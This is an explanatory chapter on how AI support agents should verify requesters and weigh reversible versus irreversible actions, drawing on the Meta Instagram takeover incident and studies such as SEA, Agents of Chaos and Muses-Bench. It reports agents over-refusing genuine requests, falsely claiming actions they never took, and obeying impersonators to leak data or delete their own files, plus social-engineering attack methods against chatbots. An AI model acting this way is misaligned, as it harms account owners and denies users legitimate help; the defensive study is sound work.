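A request can be clear, and nothing may block the agent from carrying it out, even when the requester has no right to make it. The agent has to check separately whether the requester is who they say they are (authentication), whether they belong to the customer's organization, and whether they are allowed to make decisions about this system.

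Suppose a company's finance director signs in to the support chat with her own password and security key. She asks the agent for read access to the personnel files before a meeting about redundancies. Her sign-in shows who she is, and the staff directory shows that she still works there. But the company's list of system owners names the head of HR as the only person who may grant access to those files. She passes the first two checks and fails the third, despite her seniority. She may have an excellent reason, which the head of HR can consider when deciding whether to grant access.

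Other requesters fail an earlier check. A contractor whose contract ended last month can prove his identity but no longer works for the customer. An impostor should fail the identity check, which comes first. If the agent misses him there, the other two checks won't catch him, because the records will correctly show that the person he is imitating works there and has authority.

| Question | Record that can answer it | What people tend to accept instead |
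|---|---|---|
| Is this the person they claim to be? | A sign-in through the customer's identity system, or a call to a number already on file | A name, an employee number, a familiar tone |
| Do they belong to the customer? | The current staff directory | An email signature |
| May they decide about this system? | The customer's list of owners and approvers | A job title, or confidence |

### The Instagram takeovers

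In spring 2026 the first check failed thousands of times at Meta. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted tool for people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. Users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system didn't properly check that the address they gave matched the one on the account, so it sent reset links to addresses that had never been linked to the account.

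Anyone who received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone. A hijacker could then read the owner's direct messages, date of birth and contact details. Meta says it doesn't know what information, if any, the hijackers looked at.

SecurityWeek reports that Meta told Maine's attorney general 20,225 people were affected. This is an upper limit, since some of the people who reset a password this way may have been the real owners. The hijacked accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Maine's listing dates the first takeovers to around 17 April, and Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. That averages up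 to 450 accounts a day over 45 days. A circuit breaker on reset links going to unfamiliar addresses might have exposed the problem much sooner.

Meta switched off the tool on the day of the discovery, cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected users authenticate again. It also promised to fix the check before bringing the tool back.

Meta and the press describe the failure differently. Meta says the tool "worked properly" and the bug was in "a separate code path". 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report, says hackers asked the support chatbot to change the email address on an account, and it did. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* adds that the attacks reportedly continued after Meta announced a fix.

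They also disagree about two-factor authentication. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, writes that the new email address let hackers complete it, whereas Meta's letter implies that two-factor authentication kept them out. The reports may be using the term differently. According to *this week in security*, the chatbot sent a verification code to the hacker's own address. Such a code shows that the requester can read the mailbox, but not that they own the account.

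Neither account is neutral, because Meta was writing to regulators about its own mistake and the press relied partly on hackers' claims and videos. Still, the two are mostly compatible: the chatbot did what it was asked, and no system behind it blocked the request.

Meta's account and the press's account suggest different repairs. If Meta is right, the faulty check was in ordinary software, so a stricter model would have been a poor remedy. Every route to a password reset should then pass through a single check in the service that issues the link, and the tests should include requests that the service must refuse. If the press is right, the chatbot could choose where a link or code was sent, and no model should be able to do that.

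A provider can make both repairs at once with a reset tool that accepts only an account name. The service looks up the address on file and sends the reset link there, so even if an impostor fools the agent, the only result is an unexpected email to the real owner. Changing the address on file becomes a separate task with stricter checks. Willison (2026) similarly concludes that a support bot should never be able to complete an account takeover in one step.

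According to Meta, two-factor authentication protected people because the tool reset only their passwords. An agent that can also replace the second factor, as human help desks often can, removes that protection.

### Clorox and Cognizant

Clorox, the cleaning-products company, is suing Cognizant, which ran its IT service desk from 2013 to 2023, over a cyberattack in August 2023. Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* reports that the agreed procedure required the service desk to verify callers with MyID, Clorox's identity system, before resetting anything, and to notify the relevant staff afterwards. Clorox alleges that a criminal phoned twice in one day, posed as an employee and got past every check. Call transcripts reportedly show service-desk staff giving out passwords and resetting two-factor authentication with little scrutiny.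 The complaint, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), alleges "no authentication questions asked".

Cognizant denies that it is to blame. It told CRN that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", that it had performed them reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*).

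The suit alleged breach of contract, breach of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim in March 2026 but let most of the $380 million case continue. That ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

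If the claims are true, the procedure was sound but staff were able to skip it. A provider can prevent this, whether its agents are human or AI, by locking the reset tool until MyID or its equivalent has confirmed the caller's identity.

Cognizant's defence also matters to anyone who sells an AI support agent, because they would be in Cognizant's position. Their contract should therefore state who verifies requesters, which system the verifier uses, and whom the verifier notifies after a reset.

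In spring 2025 hackers attacked several British retailers, and many reports linked the attacks to Scattered Spider, a group known for phoning help desks and posing as employees. The UK National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to review how their help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for highly privileged accounts. Organisations that let an AI agent reset passwords need to review how the agent authenticates people too.

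### Do agents check who is asking?

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents check a stranger's story before acting on it. The agents were personal assistants, not support agents, and had tools for making payments, reading saved passwords and calling the user's contacts. In each of 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, another model posed as someone the user might trust and tried to get money or private data.

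On the Chinese tasks, the 11 models checked an average of about 14.5% of the suspicious claims they could have checked, and the best model checked 31.6%. Attacks succeeded in 16.9% of tasks against GPT-6, the most resistant model, and in 84.3% against the least resistant. In the workplace scenarios, which are the closest to a support desk, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English.

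The user's contacts were unreachable in a quarter of the tasks, which may partly explain the low checking rates. In a second experiment, ten of the models received ordinary requests from genuine contacts, and anyone they called would have confirmed the request. Even so, no model verified first and then completed the job in more than 30% of cases. GLM-5 completed every request but verified only 10% of them beforehand.

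Some models resisted attacks by refusing many requests, including genuine ones. GPT-5.4 was among the hardest to fool in Chinese, but it refused 45.0% of the genuine Chinese requests and 37.5% of the genuine English ones. A provider that tested only attacks would have considered it one of the best models.

The researchers also added five security rules to the prompt, including one to verify the requester through an independent channel before moving money. The Chinese results for two models were:

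| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine requests verified, then completed | Genuine requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 10.0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with rules | 36.9% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with rules | 0.6% | 27.5% | 55.0% |

The rules got GLM-5 to check, which is encouraging for such an easy measure, though more than a third of attacks still worked. GPT-5.4 mostly became more suspicious. Training on simulated attacks also helped. A small model that He and colleagues trained this way verified and completed 77.5% of genuine Chinese requests, up from 12.5%, and attacks on it succeeded less than half as often.

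Agents also reported actions they hadn't taken, such as calling the police. GLM-5 made 187 of these false reports without the extra rules and 221 with them. A support agent could write "I have verified this caller" without having done so, so the reset tool should check for a verification record rather than rely on the agent's statement.

Checking a claim doesn't help if the channel used to check it is compromised. DeepSeek-v4 checked more claims than any other unmodified model, yet attacks on it succeeded in 75.0% of the Chinese tasks. In a quarter of all tasks, accomplices controlled the channels and confirmed the false story. In one conversation, an agent contacted all five people or services available to it, heard the same lie from each, and sent $6,550.

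### Agents that trusted the wrong channel

Real people trying to mislead agents found similar weaknesses. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks probing six agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. The study looked for ways agents can fail and didn't measure how often they do.

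The agents mostly obeyed any request that didn't look harmful, even if it didn't come from the owner. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, after he complained and pressed for speed. Another refused to give a researcher the Social Security number contained in an email, then handed over the whole email, number included, when the researcher asked for that instead.

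In another test, a researcher changed his display name to match the owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that his permanent user ID was wrong and refused. In a new private channel, the agent had no record of that exchange, accepted the name, and deleted its own memory and configuration files on his instructions. The permanent ID was available in both channels, but the agent had no fixed rule to check it.

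In one case, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. The story was false, and both agents correctly refused to cooperate. But they checked the story by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine. The owner said yes, but an impostor would have said the same. The agents then treated their agreement with each other as further confirmation, although both had relied on the same account.

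The researcher offered other kinds of proof, and the agents rejected them all. One reasonably objected that he was choosing his own test. But a real owner who had lost the account would also have been refused, with no way to regain control. A support agent needs at least one other way to verify ownership that neither claimant controls, such as a person at the customer's organization who can meet the owner face to face.

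### Several users with different authority

Even if the agent knows exactly who everyone is, it still has to apply the third check. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark, Muses-Bench, and tests 26 models on it. In one scenario, the model guards a resource such as a salary database, which an HR director may consult and an engineer may not. Both talk to the model over ten rounds, and in some versions the unauthorized user invents an authorization or applies pressure. One score, out of 100, measures how well the model keeps the data from people who aren't entitled to it, and another measures how well it serves those who are.

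| Model | Protecting the data | Serving entitled users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.2 never leaked but often failed the people it was supposed to help, while Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. GLM-5.3 did well on both, so a provider doesn't have to accept either failure.

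Protection also weakened as conversations continued. Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth, so a short test would have made it look nearly perfect. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker, but in none when entitled users were also present. A support agent usually talks to one person at a time, so its provider should test it that way.

Models can also confuse seniority with authority. In a separate test, users gave conflicting instructions, and the prompt stated that authority followed ownership of the task, not job title. Often an intern or other junior employee had the highest authority. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% when titles matched authority to 63.6% when they didn't, while three other models showed no clear change. An agent with this weakness might give the finance director access to personnel files because of their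 title.

Putting the customer's records in the prompt may not help the agent judge who is entitled to a change. When the researchers supplied a verified list of everyone's identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B became more accurate, Sonnet 4.5 became less accurate, and the effect on two other models could have been chance. Yang, Zhu and colleagues recommend checking authorization outside the model and deriving authority from an explicit policy that people can audit and contest. The tests used simulated offices and staff, so the exact scores may not carry over to real ones, but the inconsistency between models is reason enough to follow that advice.

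### Authority comes from records

In each of these failures, the agent treated something in the conversation as proof. A safer rule is that nothing a requester writes can establish who they are or what they may decide. Under this rule, the agent uses the conversation to learn what the requester wants and which records to look up.

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, turn this rule into software. Each risky tool has a set *α* of authorization facts that must hold before the agent can use it. The software keeps a set *s* of facts established so far, and shows the tool to the agent only when

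*α* ⊆ *s*

which means that every required fact is already in *s*. Only trusted sources, such as a verification service or an explicit confirmation step, may add authorization facts. Emails, web pages and documents that the agent reads cannot. For a password reset, *α* might contain "the identity system has verified this requester as the owner of this account within the last ten minutes".

In tests with seven models, basing access to risky tools on authorization facts removed all unauthorized access and still let the agents finish tasks that needed those tools. The protection collapsed when the researchers allowed planted text to forge the facts. It also can't stop an agent from using an authorized tool on the wrong target, so the fact has to name the account.

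### Checking a request step by step

Suppose someone contacts support chat claiming to be a company's payroll manager. They say they have lost their phone and ask the agent to register a new one for two-factor authentication, adding that salaries must go out by five o'clock. They also supply a number to call.

1. **Use the contacts already on file.** The agent ignores the number in the message and looks up the payroll manager and their supervisor in the customer's directory. Checking a claim through a separate channel already on record is out-of-band verification.
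2. **Look at when those contacts last changed.** A phone number that somebody replaced yesterday is a warning, because an impostor may have changed it in preparation for this request. The agent should use an older contact or pass the case to a person.
3. **Pick a channel that the story doesn't put in doubt.** Whoever has the lost phone could answer it, so a call to that number proves little. The supervisor could instead confirm the request after seeing the payroll manager in person.
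4. **Check authority for this exact change.** Most employees may replace their own phone, but the customer might require a second approver for any account that can make payments.
5. **Tell the old contacts.** After the change, software sends a notice to every address and number that was on file beforehand, so that the real payroll manager can object if the request was false.

The five o'clock deadline should make the agent more careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that one request in 1,000 comes from an impostor, and that 80% of impostors press for speed, compared with 20% of genuine requesters. About one in 250 urgent requests then comes from an impostor, four times the overall rate. Nearly all urgent requests are still genuine, so the agent shouldn't refuse a request because it is urgent, but it should insist on every step and perhaps add a second confirmation. If the requester asks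 the agent to skip a step because of the deadline, the agent should hand the case to a person.

The agent can often meet the deadline without granting access. Here it could alert the payroll manager's deputy, whose details are in the directory, and the deputy could send the salaries.

The agent should also consider the requests in a conversation together. He et al. found that attackers often began with a trivial request and worked up to more serious ones, while the agents judged each request separately. On a support desk, a requester might ask for a colleague's extension, then the name of the colleague's manager, then a password reset. A careless help desk might accept the first two answers as proof of identity for the reset.

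### How to refuse

If the payroll manager's identity remains unconfirmed, the agent might write:

> I can't register a new phone from this chat. I've passed the request to your company's account recovery contacts, and they will contact you using the details on file. Your office's support desk can also help you in person. If you saved a backup code, I can explain how to use it in the meantime.

This message doesn't reveal which check failed, what details are on file or who can approve the change. An impostor who learned the approver's name would know who to impersonate next. The offer of help is harmless because general instructions are useful only to someone who already has a code.

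The agent can be more open with the finance director, who has proved her identity. It can explain that the owner of the personnel files has to approve her request, and offer to forward it. It doesn't need to name the owner, but it can if the company already publishes its list of owners to staff.

When two people claim the same identity, as in the Discord case, the agent shouldn't choose between them. It can pause high-risk changes from both until someone at the customer confirms who is genuine. An attacker could make a false claim just to cause this pause, so the pause should be short and leave the account's everyday functions working.

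### What strict checks cost genuine users

Strict checks are hardest on people with ordinary problems. For example, someone who changes their phone number and forgets to update their account is locked out because the account still lists the old number.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a support desk receives 1,000 account recovery requests a month. Ten come from impostors, and 8% of the 990 genuine requesters have no working contact on file. Requiring verification through a contact on file would stop any impostor who doesn't control one, and would send about 79 genuine requesters to a human. At 20 minutes each, that is about 26 hours of staff time a month. A model that turned away genuine users as often as GPT-5.4 did in the SEA tests would refuse between 371 and 446 genuine requesters, most of whom a simple call could have verified.

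For a company, 26 hours is a modest amount of time to give to protecting accounts that can move money or change systems. A free consumer service with many millions of users would need a huge staff to offer the same help, and its users have no supervisor or office to vouch for them. A tool like Meta's is attractive because a person who can't recover an account may lose years of messages and photographs.

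Some measures reduce the harm to both. The provider can ask users to register two recovery contacts or save backup codes in advance. It can also require people who have lost every contact to wait. The agent notifies all the old addresses and completes the recovery after, say, 48 hours if nobody objects and the requester has passed another check, such as showing identity documents to staff. The wait alone isn't enough, because the owner may simply no longer read messages sent to those addresses.

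The customer should choose how strict to be for each kind of account. Human support staff need the same enforced checks as the agent. Otherwise, an impostor whom the agent refuses will ask to speak to a person.

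## How should the chance of undoing an action change what the agent may do?

Identity checks and approvals sometimes fail, and an agent that passes both can still misread a fault. The harm then depends partly on whether someone can undo the action. If a rollback isn't possible, the next best option is compensation, which makes up for an action without restoring the exact earlier state. For example, if a support agent orders the wrong laptop, the provider can cancel the order but can't recover the cancellation fee.

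In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue that no algorithm can avoid such costs once an agent has acted. Their proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but it leads to the useful advice that an agent should have tools whose effects it can reverse and should leave irreversible steps until last. An agent moving a mailbox to a new server should copy the mail, check that the user can open it, and only then delete the old mailbox.

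### What counts as undoing an action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone recorded the whole earlier state before the change, or the system keeps a history of it.
- The agent can write that state back with the access it already has, without help from another person.
- No outsider has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

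Suppose an agent accidentally makes a private folder public for ten minutes. The agent can find the old setting in the log and restore it. But if a stranger downloaded a file in the meantime, restoring the setting doesn't delete the stranger's copy.

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The support examples here are new.

| Class | Meaning | Support example | Suggested policy |
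|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Reading a server's disk usage | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Editing a private settings file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Buying a licence that the provider can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Resetting a password, or restarting a shared server | Ask every time |
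| R4 | Irreversible | Sending a customer's logs to an outside vendor | Never act without explicit authorization |

An action with several effects has the same class as its worst effect, and an unfamiliar action counts as R4. A provider can move an action to R1 by saving a copy first, but if the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. Saving a copy does not lower the class of a disclosure.

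Some of the suggested policies are too strict for a help desk. Anything that changes credentials is at least R3, so the agent would have to ask a person before every password reset, the most common job such agents do today. The restricted reset tool described earlier is a better safeguard than a person approving hundreds of resets a day.

### How many tools can an agent reverse?

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They rated 333 as changing nothing (R0) and 115 as making changes that can't be undone (R4), with the other 88 in the three classes between. By these ratings, more than half of the tools that change anything do so irreversibly. The ratings describe what the tools can do, not how often agents use them.

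The published labels are also drafts that the researchers prepared with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. The sample included all 31 tools in R1, the class in which an agent may change something without asking. Sufi kept only one of them there, which is worrying. The review isn't independent evidence, since Sufi mostly approved an AI's proposals in batches, and some of the disagreement was over whether to count every possible notification as a disclosure. Still, a provider should test the undo for its own tools before relying on a published label.

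Developers often label their tools, for example as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from the draft ratings for 118. The labels would have let an agent act without asking on 20 tools where the draft ratings required approval, and would have required approval on 41 tools where the draft ratings did not. The labels also cannot mark an action as compensable, so they don't distinguish a purchase with a small cancellation fee from a permanent deletion.

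The researchers applied the classes to 2,158 recorded agent runs. To catch leaks, their software also classed any tool that could send something outside as R4 once the agent had read data, unless the destination was on an approved list. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The software would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires confirmation before every write.

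All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data out. The result is therefore better evidence for monitoring disclosure than for rating reversibility in general. The classes also didn't reduce the number of questions. In the harmless runs, the software would have asked 1,904 questions, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. Saving copies of files beforehand would have removed only one of the 1,904. The recordings all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and a replay can't show how an agent would have reacted to a pause.

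### How a rollback can erase a colleague's work

Suppose a support agent saves a copy of a shared list of printers, then edits the list at ten o'clock. At eleven, a technician adds a new printer. At noon, the agent discovers that its edit was wrong and restores the saved copy, which undoes the edit but also removes the new printer from the list.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with text files. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later work every time. A second program restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it kept the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. A third program compared the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed only the agent's edit when the later change was in another paragraph, and left the file alone when both changes were on the same line.

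The problem is harder to notice in a database. In another test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table destroyed that row but returned the database to its original state, so a program that compared it with the original would have reported success.

An agent can often avoid this by attaching a condition to the undo. If it changed a phone extension from 4410 to 4420, the undo should be "change it back to 4410 if it is still 4420". If a colleague has since changed it to 4430, the command does nothing, and the agent can ask the colleague which number is right. Waghmare and Sufi tested conditional undos like this and found that they preserved later edits to both the same row and other rows. But the researchers made only one change at a time, so their tests don't cover two people editing at the same instant.

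### Changes that reverse themselves

Network engineers have a particular reason to want an automatic undo: a bad change to a router can cut off the connection they would use to fix it. Juniper, which makes network equipment, offers a timed commit for this in Junos, its operating system. Suppose an agent has to change a route on a branch office's router. The steps would be:

1. The agent prepares the new settings as a draft, which doesn't affect traffic, and compares the draft with the settings in use.
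2. It activates the draft with the command "commit confirmed". The router starts using the new settings and starts a timer, which by default runs for ten minutes.
3. The agent opens a fresh connection to the router. It also checks that staff in the branch can still reach their email and phones.
4. If everything works, the agent sends a second commit and the change becomes permanent.
5. If a check fails or the agent loses contact, it sends nothing. When the timer runs out, the router returns to its previous settings.

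Juniper's *Activating a Junos Configuration but Requiring Confirmation* (2012) adds that the router then notifies everyone who is logged in. The router restores the earlier configuration itself, so the undo works even when nobody can reach the router. If nobody responds, the outcome is safe, as it should also be when an approval request goes unanswered.

Mike (2022), a network operator on an industry mailing list, recalls typing errors that meant sending someone to a site hours away. He calls these "a thing of the past" for people who use the timed commit. The timer can also undo a good change if an engineer forgets to confirm it. Owen notes in *junos config commit question* that Junos records the reversal as a separate change, so the engineer can restore the lost settings.

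The timer protects the branch only if the agent properly carries out the checks in step 3. If it confirms as soon as it can reconnect, it has shown only that the router is reachable, and the phones may still not work. According to Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, a program can also extend the deadline any number of times and set a single delay of up to 4,294,967,295 seconds, or about 136 years. The gateway between the agent and the router should therefore limit how long the agent can postpone the deadline.

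Cisco's *Configuration Replace and Configuration Rollback* (2011) describes an equivalent. The router saves its current settings, and the engineer sets a timer and makes the change. If the router doesn't receive the command "configure confirm" before the timer runs out, it reverts. An engineer can also have the router revert if a command fails. Cisco's version returns the router to a saved file, so it removes every change since the save, including other people's. A ten-minute timer limits that danger because colleagues are unlikely to have changed much in that time.

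Cisco routers can also keep an archive of saved settings. The archive holds ten versions by default and 14 at most, and the router deletes the oldest to make room. If an agent saves a version before each small change, its eleventh save would, at the default limit, delete the last version from before the agent began work. The provider should keep that version somewhere else.

The same approach works outside networks. Hurley (2026), in *how reversible is an agentic mistake*, describes scripts that write an "undo file" as they run, which records either the original state or the exact steps to restore it. Changes made by a fixed script that disables one named account and writes such a file are easier to reverse than changes made by an agent that works out its own commands each time.

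The usual way to make a deletion reversible is to hide the item at once but destroy it only later. Railway, for example, now waits 48 hours before destroying a volume that any program has deleted. The delay has to be longer than someone would take to notice the item is missing, so two days is too short for a report that a customer opens only at the end of each quarter.

Delaying deletion can also cause problems. In the backup example, moving last year's backups into a recycle bin on the same disk would free no space, so the agent would need to move them to another disk. Sometimes the customer needs data to disappear immediately, for example because someone published private records by mistake. The agent can then block access at once and leave the permanent deletion to a person.

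### When a change cuts off the means of repair

On 4 October 2021, Facebook disconnected itself from the internet during routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that joins its data centres. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the outage to the system that manages the backbone's capacity. According to BTW Media, a command meant to measure the available capacity disconnected the whole backbone instead. Facebook had a tool for checking such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

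An automatic safety measure then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses. When they lost contact with the data centres, they withdrew the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. Communications of the ACM explains that the rest of the internet could no longer find the servers, although they were still working.

The engineers presumably knew how the network had been set up an hour earlier, but they couldn't get in to restore it. Their normal route into the data centres used the network that was down, their backup route had also failed, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they would have used for the repair. ThousandEyes' *facebook outage analysis* puts the outage at more than seven hours.

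A timed commit might have shortened Facebook's outage, depending on what caused it. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* calls the cause a configuration change, which a router could reverse by itself when the timer ran out. Facebook's account describes a command but doesn't identify it. If the command didn't change saved settings, the router would have had nothing to restore.

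A support agent can lock itself out in the same way on a smaller scale. It might repair a company's single sign-on service using an account that signs in through that service, or restart the virtual private network that carries its own connection. Before such a change, software outside the agent should check whether the agent's connection, its account or the backups depend on the system being changed. If any of them do, the agent needs either an undo that runs on that system or a second way in that doesn't pass through it. Someone has to test the second way in, since Facebook's backup access failed when the company needed it.

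### Agents that undo their own repairs

Some research systems build rollback into the agent. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system for repairing cloud services in which separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it, try a repair and, if necessary, undo the repair. The system scores how bad the situation is:

*μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

Here *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w*s are weights. The system records the state and the score, then tries up to 20 commands. It keeps the result if the service hasn't crashed and *μ* is no higher than before. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands, most recent first.

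In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 before bringing it down to 11, so the system keeps the upgrade. In another, faulty software raises the score to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Since no attempt can leave the score higher than it was before, the service never ends up worse than it started, however many repairs the system tries.

This guarantee holds only if every undo works perfectly and nobody else changes the service meanwhile. STRATUS lets only one of its agents make changes at a time, and it rejects commands it can't reverse or converts them into reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

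On 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark, STRATUS solved nine (69.2%), while the best competing agent solved 46.2%. STRATUS solved two when it could not retry, and three when it could retry but not undo failed attempts. So nearly all the benefit of retrying depended on undoing the failed attempt first, presumably because the changes left by one failed repair make the next one harder.

The numbers are small, and the model was GPT-4o, from 2024. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight problems it relied on the simulated faults disappearing when it restarted the affected component. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix real faults. Several companies already use more recent systems, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, notes that every report from production comes from the company that built the agent.

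The score also counts only what the monitoring can detect. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm while a script deleted 883 sites, and a change that exposes private records wouldn't raise the score. STRATUS keeps a repair even if it leaves the score unchanged, so useless changes could accumulate on a customer's system. A support agent should reverse any change that didn't help, unless someone has a reason to keep it.

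*POLAR*, the screening system discussed earlier, scores how reversible an action is before the agent takes it. A person writes down in advance how to reverse each tool's effects, how confident they are that the reversal will work, and what would still be lost. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a partial one somewhat less, and an irreversible action 0. If that person is 95% confident that the agent can cancel a licence and counts the fee as a 10% loss, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A plan with several steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step brings the whole plan to zero. POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80.

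Kang, Cho and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, shop and telecom support tasks. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The gains were mostly for weaker models on airline tasks, while the two strongest models usually did worse with POLAR. In the shop tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to request.

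The gains may not have come from measuring reversibility. In a follow-up with one model on the airline tasks, the full system improved the average score by 0.080, while a version that blocked nearly every change improved it by 0.087. This suggests that the weak model benefited mainly from doing less. The tests also didn't measure whether the blocked actions would have harmed anyone.

### Why a reversible action can still be harmful

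The agent should not be allowed to take an action just because it can undo it. The simplest reason is downtime, which a rollback can't reverse. Restarting a hospital's phone system might take two minutes and leave every setting exactly as it was, but nobody could reach the hospital by phone during those two minutes.

Disclosure also can't be fully undone. When an agent's bad advice exposed data to engineers at Meta who should not have seen it, the company could revoke their access but could not erase their knowledge of anything they had already read.

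Small reversible changes can also add up. Suppose an agent gives one employee administrator rights on a laptop so the employee can install a printer, and then does the same for 200 others. It could withdraw each grant in seconds, but if nobody asks it to, the company has 201 laptops that are easier to attack. POLAR's weakest-step score would be the same for one grant as for 201. The provider's cap on each type of change should therefore count grants that are still in force, and each grant should expire automatically.

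A rollback does reduce *L*, the loss from an unwanted action in the earlier rule about when to ask. Roughly,

*L* = *d* × *t* + *u* + (1 − *s*) × *F*

where *d* is the loss per hour while the change is in force, *t* is the number of hours before someone reverses it, *u* is the cost of reversing it, *s* is the chance that the reversal works, and *F* is the further loss if it doesn't.

In the earlier mail-server example, there is a 1% chance that the customer doesn't want the change, and asking costs $30. Suppose the change costs $500 an hour while it lasts, reversing it costs $50 and works 95% of the time, and a failed reversal costs $20,000. All of these figures are invented.

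| Situation | *L* | Average loss from not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices within an hour | $1,550 | $15.50 |
| Nobody notices for a day | $13,050 | $130.50 |
| Noticed within an hour, but the reversal works only half the time | $10,550 | $105.50 |

The agent should go ahead without asking only in the first case, because the loss that even a perfect reviewer could prevent is smaller than the loss from stopping to ask. The setting and the undo command are the same in all three cases. How quickly somebody notices a problem matters as much as whether an undo exists, and an untested undo may be of very little use. A provider can catch problems sooner by running checks after each change, and can make the undo more reliable by regularly practising it on a spare system.

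Like the original rule, the calculation applies only to changes that the agent already has authority to make.

Irreversible actions aren't always dangerous, either. Deleting an installer's leftover temporary files is permanent but harmless. If a provider required approval for every irreversible action, its reviewers would waste attention on such deletions.

### What the agent should do after a mistake

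Once an agent realises that it has made an unwanted change, it should first stop making changes, including any it has scheduled, and stop any other copies of itself that are applying the same fix. If a timed rollback is already running, the agent should let it finish.

The agent should then preserve evidence and anything that might help recovery. It can save the logs and a copy of the current state, and ask the owner to pause jobs that delete old snapshots. After an accidental deletion, nothing should write to the affected disk, because new data may overwrite files that a specialist could still recover.

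Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether its change went through. Suppose it orders a replacement phone and the connection drops before the supplier's system replies. If it orders again, the customer may get two phones. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of lost reply on 12 business tasks, including payments and database changes. Agents completed 83.54% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a reply went missing, they finished correctly in only 46.72% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Simply trying again caused a duplicate payment, message or other effect in 53.33% of runs.

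The main tests used two small open models, although the researchers found a similar gap with commercial ones. The remedy depends more on the tools than on the model. If each request carries a unique key, the receiving system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Keys raised the success rate on the two payment tasks to 100%, from 40% on one and 65% on the other. But half of the 12 tasks used systems with no protection against duplicates, and keys made no difference on those. With these systems, the agent should check whether the order exists before it tries again, and ask a person if it can't tell.

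The agent also has to report the mistake promptly and accurately, to the customer's contact on record as well as to the requester. After deleting the wrong folder, it might write:

> At 14:06 I deleted the folder Invoices-2025 from server FS-02. You had asked me to delete Invoices-2015. I have made no other changes and have stopped work on this ticket. Last night's backup lists the folder, but I haven't tested whether it will restore. Files that people saved there today may not be in the backup. Please don't save anything to FS-02 until your storage administrator has looked at it.

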